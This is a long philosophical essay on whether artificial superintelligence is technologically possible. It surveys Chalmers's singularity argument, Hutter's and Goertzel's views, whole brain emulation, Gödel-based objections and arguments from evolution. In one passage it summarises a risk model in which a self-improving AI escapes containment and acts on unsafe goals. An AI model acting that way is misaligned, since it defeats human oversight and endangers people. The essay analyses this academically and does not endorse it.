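# Whether artificial superintelligence is technologically possible: the general arguments and the cases made by Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel

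## What is claimed when superintelligence is called possible

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition leaves open what the intellect consists of, though nearly all of the debate is about machines. Human-level AI is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people can do.

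The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and later writers often call it the singularity. The philosopher David Thorstad lists Bostrom and David Chalmers among its defenders, along with Good, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, all major figures from the history of AI.

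Two people can agree that superintelligence is possible and still disagree on important points. They may differ on how far it would exceed human intelligence and on what "possible" means.

### How far above the human level

Under Good's definition, a machine does not qualify if any person still beats it at even one intellectual activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Definitions in the risk literature vary between these two standards, sometimes even across papers that share authors. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) requires an AI to be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) requires much greater capability only "across a wide range of domains". A machine that outclassed everyone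 at science, engineering and strategy but could not write good jokes would meet the second paper's definition but not the first's.

Definitions differ even more on how intelligent a superintelligence must be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the paper, replaced the mouse with an ant. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, keeps Chalmers's levels but uses "super-intelligence" for AI+ and "hyper-intelligent" for AI++, so his "super-intelligence" is one level below Chalmers's.

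In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel write 1H for the human level of intelligence and reserve "explosion" for a rise to something like 100H or 1,000H. A machine at those levels would make discoveries and inventions 100 or 1,000 times as fast as humans do. At 1,000H, an AI scientist could start the day with high-school physics and work out relativity by the end of it. Loosemore and Goertzel also describe the goal as a system as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches. They admit that nobody has a precise measure of general intelligence that extends past the human range, so 1,000H is less exact than it looks. A mouse would not arrive at relativity even with a thousand times as long, so the animal comparison is about what a mind can grasp at all, whereas 1,000H is a rate of output.

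The definitions differ on whether speed counts. For Loosemore and Goertzel, a human-level mind running a thousand times faster is more intelligent in the sense they need. Chalmers instead stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence. The difference matters because faster hardware is much easier to believe in than deeper thought. Chalmers later softened his position. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and grants that it would be at least as far beyond us as a human is beyond a dog. Whether to call that "intelligence" is then a matter of definition.

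The definitions can agree to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, as Chalmers proposes. This removes objections based on the view, held by John Searle, Ned Block and some other philosophers, that a machine could duplicate everything a person does and still lack understanding or a mind. They may be right, but a system with superintelligent outputs would change the world either way.

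### Four claims under one word

"Superintelligence is possible" can mean any of these:

- One can define a superintelligent agent without contradiction (the definitional claim).
- The laws of nature allow such an agent to exist, whether or not anyone could build it (physical possibility).
- People could build one with resources and knowledge that a civilisation like ours could acquire (technological possibility).
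- People will in fact build one (the forecast).

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and evidence for a weaker claim does not automatically carry down the list.

A perfect chess player has a short, precise definition. The definition starts by labelling every finished position as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards one move at a time. A position is won for the side to move if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. The drawing rules of chess keep every game finite, so this procedure eventually labels the opening position. The perfect player never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

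A perfect chess player is easy to define, but building one by labelling every legal position is much harder. Chess has something like 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. A machine that labelled a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> years, and a billion such machines would still need some 200,000 times the present age of the universe. The finished table does not obviously violate the laws of physics, since at one atom per position it would fit in a lump of silicon about 150 kilometres across, but it is hard to see how anyone could make it. A perfect player of the board game Go is just as easy to define, but a table with one atom per position could not fit in the observable universe, which has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, because Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions.

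These numbers rule out a table, but nobody has proved that perfect play requires one, and a compact rule might exist. More importantly, chess programs have beaten every human for years without being anywhere near perfect in this sense. The fact that nobody can build an ideal system therefore tells us little about whether people can build one far above the human level. The same applies to AIXI, Hutter's mathematically ideal agent, which nobody can build because it has unlimited computation by definition.

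Showing that physics permits superintelligence does not show that people could build it. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its title with Bostrom's book, accepts that superintelligence is very likely possible according to known physics, but gives little weight to arguments that stop at "in principle". Goertzel points out that classical thermodynamics also permits a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken, which nobody worries about. The example is aimed at a different thesis of Bostrom's, about which goals an intelligent system could have, but it applies here too. Physics permits the chicken only as a fluke, whereas the claim that people could build a superintelligence requires some account of a route they could follow.

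### When "sufficient progress" says nothing

People who call superintelligence possible often add "given sufficient progress". If "sufficient" means "as much as the job requires", the claim is empty, since it is true of anything that people could build it once they were able to. If it means "some amount of progress, however large", the claim has content but is close to a claim of physical possibility, because a civilisation with unlimited time, energy and knowledge could presumably build most things that the laws of nature allow, including the silicon asteroid full of chess positions.

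A speaker has to limit at least one of these to say something about technology. A limit on energy and matter excludes the asteroid. A limit on knowledge excludes designs that require understanding nobody could reach, and some sceptics think superintelligence requires such understanding. Chalmers reports the AI researcher Igor Aleksander's objection that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would take complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. The reply is that copying a brain by brute force, or evolving and training a machine, would take much less knowledge.

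Time limits matter most in practice. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The failure of that prediction did little to weaken the claim that people could build one, because the argument about machines designing machines sets no deadline. The lack of a deadline makes the claim robust but also rather hard to test.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers states the case with its limits showing, which is why it makes a useful frame:

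1. There will be AI before long, barring defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, barring defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, barring defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, barring defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. The time allowed for the conclusion is roughly the sum of the three.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the step to AI, which he calls the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate. The other is that evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced human-level intelligence once. The step from AI to AI+, the extension premise, depends on how the first AI is made, because only some methods are easy to improve on. Chalmers gives human reproduction as an example of a method that reliably produces human-level intelligence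 but can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Programs and learning algorithms tend to improve after the first version.

The step from AI+ to AI++, the amplification premise, makes Good's reasoning explicit. It needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If that thesis is false, intelligence can level off before reaching AI++. For example, if a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain will never pass about 21%, however many generations follow. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers concedes that there is no "knockdown argument" that AI++ is possible, because so much depends on this thesis, and says he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on it.

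Chalmers frames the argument so that it doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, which many researchers doubt exists. He considers a capacity G, such as programming ability, where having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode, and so will any other capacity that rises with G, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. Whether a given capacity rises with G must be settled case by case, and wisdom is a less promising candidate than calculation. Goertzel credits Chalmers with showing clearly that the argument survives even if "intelligence" is a vague concept.

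Chalmers defines defeaters as anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a decision not to go on. He rejects the looser definition, anything that would prevent a singularity, because it would make the conclusion nearly trivial. His argument is phrased as a forecast, but once bad luck and lack of motive are excluded, it becomes a claim about capacity. Of the four claims above, he is in effect arguing for technological possibility, within a time limit.

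One weakness of the argument is how it treats shortages of resources. In 2010 Chalmers allowed that a shortage might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. The reply lists resource limitations among the defeaters, so a superintelligence that needed more energy than any civilisation could gather would not be a counterexample to the argument. But anyone who wants to establish that superintelligence is technologically possible has to count such a shortage against that possibility.

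The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops as well, so intelligence will reach AI++ anyway if one waits. Chalmers replies that three points a decade for 300 years comes to 90 points, which might reach AI+ but falls far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. Hanson would have a point if the conclusion did not include the deadline "within centuries". Allowing centuries also makes the premises easier to defend. If someone objects that the brain is too complex to emulate soon, Chalmers can add another century or two.

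Hanson's complaint was one of 26 contributions to a symposium on the paper, which filled two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. By Chalmers's rough count, four contributors, including Hutter, thought a singularity likely; about eleven, including Goertzel, leaned that way or were sympathetic; three were mildly sceptical; and seven rejected the idea outright.

Hutter agrees with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper but thinks it sidesteps the question of what intelligence is. He gives a mathematical definition and uses it to ask what an intelligence explosion would mean and whether intelligence has an upper limit.

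Goertzel approaches the question mainly as an engineer. He designs systems meant to have general intelligence, and argues that people can build one and that nothing known would hold it near the human level. His symposium article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), discusses a possible defeater, a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers that people might build to postpone a singularity or prevent it forever. In that scenario, people have reached AI+ and may well be able to go further, but AI++ never comes, so the forecast fails even though superintelligence remains technologically possible.

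### Possibility in a risk model

The distinction has a practical use in risk analysis. Barrett and Baum describe how a superintelligence might cause a global catastrophe with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which conditions must combine to produce a failure. Theirs has six main conditions, and all six must hold:

- superintelligence from a self-improving AI is possible;
- people create a "seed AI" able to start the process;
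- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum rightly list possibility and creation as separate conditions. They assign no probabilities, but their structure implies that the chance of catastrophe by this route equals the chance that superintelligence is possible, multiplied by the chance that the other five conditions hold if it is. Someone who gives possibility one chance in ten therefore cannot consistently put this risk above one in ten, however pessimistic they are about containment.

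The first condition in the tree, possibility, combines more than one question. Barrett and Baum mention one debate about whether self-improvement to superintelligence could ever be physically possible, and another about whether humans are capable of bringing it about. The condition also covers only one path, recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, which then continues the work. If that path stalled, people might still reach superintelligence through patient human research, but the condition would be false.

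*Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), by the logician Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, argues that it is far from certain that humans could ever create human-level AI, or that such an AI could create something more intelligent. In the Chalmers symposium, Bringsjord made a stronger argument from the theory of computation. A machine with the power of an ordinary computer can never create one of a more powerful computational class, so he concluded that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers's reply seems decisive against this version. Computational class is not what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. If human minds are ordinary computations, then a mouse, an ape and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it. The milder doubt, that nobody has shown humans can create such AI, needs a different kind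 of answer.

Bostrom and Goertzel agree that superintelligence is possible, though they disagree sharply about its danger. Baum and colleagues modelled the dispute with three points of disagreement: whether humans could judge an AI's values, whether humans could give it good values, and whether it could arrive at good values by itself.

### From possible to inevitable

Much public argument treats the claim that superintelligence could be built as a claim that it will be. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find this habit among people who expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across many tasks, to transform society. The "strong" version of this expectation treats the transformation as certain. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge held that the singularity was coming even though nobody could predict the technical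 process behind it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has called it our destiny. The "weak" version treats the transformation as a likely possibility. Fisher and Severini cite Bostrom as an example. In 2009 he said such a radical change depended on two conditions he thought likely but not guaranteed: current trends in technology have to continue, and superintelligence has to be technologically feasible.

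Hutter leans towards the strong version at one point. He suggests that a singularity may already be unavoidable because resisting technology and markets is politically very difficult, and he compares humanity to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the engines. The comparison concerns what people will choose and assumes that they are able to build a superintelligence. Hutter also warns in the same paper that engineering difficulties may stop the process early.

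Fisher and Severini argue that believing superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about. Companies and governments that think a rival will build it anyway have strong reason to race. That seems right, but belief can have this effect only if superintelligence is already possible.

They require anyone who says that general AI is on the horizon to show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. To call the outcome inevitable, one must be certain of all three. That is a fair standard for inevitability, but only the first requirement bears on whether superintelligence is possible. Exponential growth affects when it would arrive. A civilisation whose technology advanced slowly for six hundred years, with long periods of stagnation, could still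 build a superintelligence.

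## The brain as proof that human-level intelligence can be a physical mechanism

Human brains already do everything that a human-level AI would have to do. If a brain is a physical mechanism, then at least one physical mechanism has human-level intelligence, and what remains is whether people could make another one out of different materials. The most literal way to do so would be whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed software copy of a particular brain on a computer. Chalmers builds an argument on it:

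1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, barring defeaters, there will be AI.

By "machine", Chalmers means only a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to fit that description, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The second premise rests on the claim that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy. The third is nearly true by definition, because he counts something as an emulation only if it reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour.

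Even the best-known critics of AI mostly accept the first premise. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but allows that it is a mechanical system. John Searle denies that running a program is enough for understanding, yet called our bodies and brains machines, as the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*

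Rejecting the premise requires something like Cartesian dualism, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Such a mind would have to make neurons fire in ways that their physical surroundings don't explain, and nobody has reliably recorded that. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this kind. He adds that people might be able to emulate even a nonphysical process, though that isn't obvious, and he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

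### Two Church–Turing theses

Most of the technical argument is about the second premise, and it often involves the "Church–Turing thesis". That name covers two quite different claims, both of which refer to Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of calculation, a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. Given enough time, it can compute anything that a laptop can.

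*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the two claims in parallel form:

- **Ordinary Church–Turing thesis:** a function is *effectively* calculable if and only if a deterministic Turing machine can compute it.
- **Physical Church–Turing thesis:** a function is *physically* calculable if and only if a deterministic Turing machine can compute it.

In logic, "effectively" means by a mechanical method that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper and no insight. The ordinary thesis is therefore about methods, while the physical thesis is about what nature can do, so the evidence for the first does not carry over to the second. Logicians accept the ordinary thesis because it fits every earlier notion of mechanical calculation, but *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* points out that this leaves open whether some physical system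 computes things that no Turing machine can.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", as quoted in *Simulation Quantization* (2014). The physicist Michael Nielsen recommends a weaker version, in which the machine can approximate any such system to any desired accuracy. The emulation argument requires only this weaker version, and only for brains.

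Hutter assumes the physical thesis "without further argument" for the human mind and body and the environment, though he calls the assumption "seldom essential". Nobody has proved the thesis, and mathematicians have found differential equations whose solutions no computer can compute, even from computable starting conditions. But it would be surprising if thinking depended on anything like that. Brains are warm and noisy, and the noise would quickly disrupt any skill that relied on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage.

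Hutter also seems right that the thesis matters little to whether human-level machines are possible. If it is false and brains do use some uncomputable process, that process still takes place in about a kilogram and a half of tissue, and engineers might learn to build devices that exploit it. Chalmers gives this reply to Penrose, and a similar one to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules for symbols. The argument doesn't require the artificial system to be a computer.

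The bigger limitation of the physical thesis is that it doesn't account for how much computation an emulation would need. In general, an exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each takes 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain has around 10<sup>26</sup> atoms. Nobody will ever emulate a brain by writing out its exact quantum state on an ordinary computer, so the second premise holds as a claim about technology only if an emulation can leave out almost all of the physical detail.

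### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match the human mind, and Penrose later developed the argument. It starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could grind out theorems. The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that a machine M produces exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician, H, would ever accept as proved.
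2. M follows fixed rules, so its outputs are the theorems of some formal system S.
3. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S is consistent, G is true and S cannot prove it.
4. H can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So H accepts a truth that M never produces, which contradicts step 1. Since M could have been any machine, no machine matches H.

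Step 3 is solid mathematics, but step 4 is not. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. The usual formal systems can prove that conditional too, so it gives H no advantage. To conclude that G is true, H has to know that S is consistent, and S is supposed to describe all of H's own mathematical ability. The argument therefore assumes that the human reasoner is consistent and knows it.

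People are not reliable judges of whether a set of axioms is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the computational theory of mind, openly relies on an idealised mathematician, H. It assumes that H never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust each system in question, and that a single fixed machine has to capture all of H's mathematics. Real mathematicians make mistakes. They also learn new methods from each other, so they should be compared with a machine that learns too.

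Suppose H is consistent but can't establish that it is. Then H is in the same position as a consistent machine, which can't prove its own Gödel sentence either. H might well be a machine that can't recognise its own program.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) adds that even if people could always see the truth of Gödel sentences, the abilities they use to cope with the world might still be computable. A machine that couldn't recognize such sentences as true could presumably still do physics or run a company.

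### Are brains too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the Gödel route and attack the second premise from another direction in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Landgrebe runs an AI company and Smith is a philosopher. Saba (2022), in a review of the book, called it perhaps the strongest argument anyone has made against human-level AI. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Their argument, slightly simplified, is:

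1. The only way to engineer human-level AI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such models for complex systems.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

They use "impossible" to mean "not ever", and they also apply the claim to machines with the general cognitive performance of a crow. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

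Landgrebe and Smith list seven features of complex systems, which Simon (2023) summarizes in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The parts of such a system change over time, and different kinds of parts interact in their own ways. Several fundamental forces act at once. Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path. An energy supply keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary with the environment keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. The weather is an everyday example, and no model can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now.

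Simon grants for the sake of argument that brains have all seven features, though it is debatable how chaotic a healthy brain is. But he argues that the purpose of the emulation matters. Chaos might prevent anyone from making a copy of you that makes every decision you will make. It doesn't follow that nobody can make a system as intelligent as some person, which is all that human-level AI requires. Similarly, meteorologists can build model hurricanes that behave like real ones, even though nobody can predict long in advance exactly where a particular hurricane will make landfall.

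This reply seems right to me about what matters most. Two double pendulums released from almost the same position will be moving completely differently within seconds. The second is then useless for predicting the first, but it still works as a double pendulum. Similarly, a slightly different breakfast might change what a mathematician works on that morning without making her any worse at mathematics.

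Simon's other example is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the tiny irregularities of a human drummer. People made music with it anyway. Similarly, a sceptic who wants to rule out artificial intelligence because machines lack something humans have must show that it is essential to intelligence, not just to being human.

Landgrebe and Smith have also argued that people cope with environments too complex for any computer to model, so something other than computation must explain how they do it. Simon doubts that people cope that well. People can't forecast next month's weather either, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. They don't cope in the sense of mastering complex systems, and if coping only means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can do that too.

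Rapaport objects to the word "impossible" because even if no known mathematics can model complex systems, it doesn't follow that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim. They cite as a precedent Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof. Their evidence is a survey of existing methods and the pessimism of eminent physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg.

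Rapaport's other criticism, that they demand a perfect model, is less fair, because their definition of an adequate model allows errors that don't matter for the purpose at hand. The dispute then depends on Simon's question about what the purpose is.

Pennachin and Goertzel had already used the comparison with perpetual motion in 2007 to make the opposite point, that well-established physical laws count strongly against perpetual motion machines but nothing in known science counts against general AI in that way. Their argument is stronger. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of thermodynamics, whereas Landgrebe and Smith name no law that an artificial brain would break, and by their own account natural brains break none.

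Their first premise is doubtful too. Many AI researchers, including Rapaport, want to find out how much of cognition is computable and have no interest in copying a brain. The first edition claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Large language models, which are not copies of a brain, now do this well enough that the claim is a poor guide to what is possible.

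### Whether a copy would think

Searle and Ned Block dispute the third premise. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers convince native speakers outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He applied the same reasoning to brain simulation by replacing the rulebook with a network of water pipes, whose valves copy the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The person working the valves still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought the pipes didn't either.

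Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, which programmers have filled in advance with a sensible answer to everything a judge might type. The machine converses faultlessly, but all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. The table could not exist in practice. If the judge types 5,000 characters in an hour, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character, the table has to cover about 10<sup>1,500</sup> different conversations. This doesn't undermine Block's argument, because he only wanted to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things.

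Chalmers believes that both objections fail because a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure also duplicates the mind. Rapaport similarly says that an emulation is sometimes the real thing, particularly where information is concerned. For example, a simulated calculator really adds numbers, even though a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

Chalmers needs none of this for his argument about superintelligence, though, because he stipulates that only behaviour and dispositions to behave count. The stipulation leaves open whether an emulation is conscious, and so whether switching it off would harm anyone, or whether a person whose brain was scanned would survive as the copy. Under it, he must also call Block's table intelligent, which hardly anyone believes it is.

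The term "dispositions" sets a demanding standard because it covers what a system would do in situations nobody has tested. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. They call such a model a simulation and reserve "emulation" for a system that reproduces the internal causes of the behaviour at some chosen level of detail.

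### How far brain emulation has come

By that standard, emulation is at an early stage. It requires a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, image them with an electron microscope and trace the neurons from slice to slice. The table shows the state of the field as Zanichelli and colleagues described it in 2025.

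| Animal | Largest map at the level of synapses | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, about ten datasets | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Adult fruit fly | Whole female brain; whole male central nervous system | Neural responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged; tracing and checking under way | Some eye-movement dynamics and responses to visual motion |
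| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Parts of the cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale test runs with heavily simplified neurons |

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a fly model connected to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, wired like a real fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form a memory, because its connections never change with experience. This is evidence that wiring determines much of behaviour, and that a model can produce recognisable behaviour without most of the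 brain's chemistry, but human-level intelligence would also require the ability to learn.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish's. The images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression. These are huge engineering problems, but researchers can take as long as they like to map preserved tissue.

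Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any living animal at once with every spike resolved, and doing so in mammals faces severe physical constraints. Emulating a human brain would therefore require working out how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody knows how to do. Researchers also don't know which details an emulation would need, and these may include hormones, non-neuronal cells and the many chemicals that adjust neural activity. This lack of knowledge is a more serious obstacle to the second premise than any argument from Gödel's theorems.

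Zanichelli and colleagues propose to close this gap by collecting complete data on small animals, learning from it how structure determines function, and applying the result to larger brains. Stanford researchers plan to start with people instead, training a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin would be useful or feasible. The twin might match recorded activity well and still be a simulation in the diary model's sense.

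The argument works even if other kinds of AI arrive before emulation. Chalmers makes no claim about which route will come first, and machine learning is far ahead of emulation today. Emulation matters to the argument because it requires little insight, provided that people can measure the right details and run the result. If nobody ever learns to infer a neuron's behaviour from its anatomy, the second premise may fail as a claim about technology. The brain would still be a physical object with human-level intelligence, but people would have to reach that level by another route, such as design, training or artificial evolution.

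## Whether evolution and learning show that intelligence can be found with feasible computation

A mechanism can exist and still be too hard to find. For example, a safe with a 100-digit combination can be opened, but a thief who tries the combinations one by one will never reach the right one. Brains show that at least one mechanism for human-level intelligence exists. Whether people can find another depends on how many candidate designs they would have to try and how much computation each trial would take.

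Natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding, which suggests that the search for it isn't hopeless. In 2024, however, a group of cognitive scientists published a theorem that they believe proves that learning from data can't produce human-like behaviour with any feasible amount of computation.

### The argument from evolution

Before Chalmers argued that people can probably match what evolution did, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

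Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. The first is that blind selection produced intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. This version depends on engineers being good at the kind of problem that evolution solved, and the evidence for that has to come from outside evolutionary history. The second is that engineers could run artificial evolution on a fast enough computer until intelligence appears. This version depends on how much computing power that would take.

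Both versions also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who wonders how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, people can't simply infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily.

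How much the effect matters depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people, and you know the set-up. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists, so you consider heads and tails equally likely. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, you favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so you consider tails 100 times as likely as heads.

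The Self-Indication Assumption is almost enough by itself to defend the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup>. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that people who accept the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution, even if all the other evidence made the hypothesis that intelligence rarely evolves a trillion trillion times as probable. But the assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided that one initially gives that idea any nonzero probability. It would be better if the argument from evolution didn't depend on this assumption.

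### Evidence from crows and octopuses

Selection effects guarantee that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that it will also evolve in separate lineages, as it did in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The human and crow lineages separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from that of humans about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

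This is good evidence that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to learning and tool use. It is weaker evidence about the steps before and after. All of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have required extraordinary luck. Octopus brains might work on principles that don't extend to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation. No other lineage has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented it by taking over the niche and driving their closest relatives extinct.

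The timing of evolution is a separate clue. The physicist Brandon Carter modelled the path to intelligence as a series of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Among planets that complete all *n* steps within a habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

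Earth is about 80% of the way through its habitable period, if it stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of planets that evolve intelligence would do so this early. With a hundred steps, only about two in ten billion would. The model thus makes a long series of hard steps very unlikely, and makes it unlikely that more than one happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

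Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the timing. The time that intelligence usually takes to evolve has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so the two are unlikely to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than Earth's habitable period, a civilisation would probably have appeared much earlier. It therefore probably takes much longer, and most planets like Earth probably never produce it. There could still be only a few hard steps, because each could be almost arbitrarily improbable.

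The difficulty of building AI depends partly on which steps in evolution were hard. If they were the origin of life and the first complex cells, AI researchers can skip them, because a computer runs on electricity and needs no metabolism. If they were in the design of neurons, engineers might find it harder to reproduce what evolution reached by luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument, but not severely, which seems fair.

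### The cost of repeating evolution

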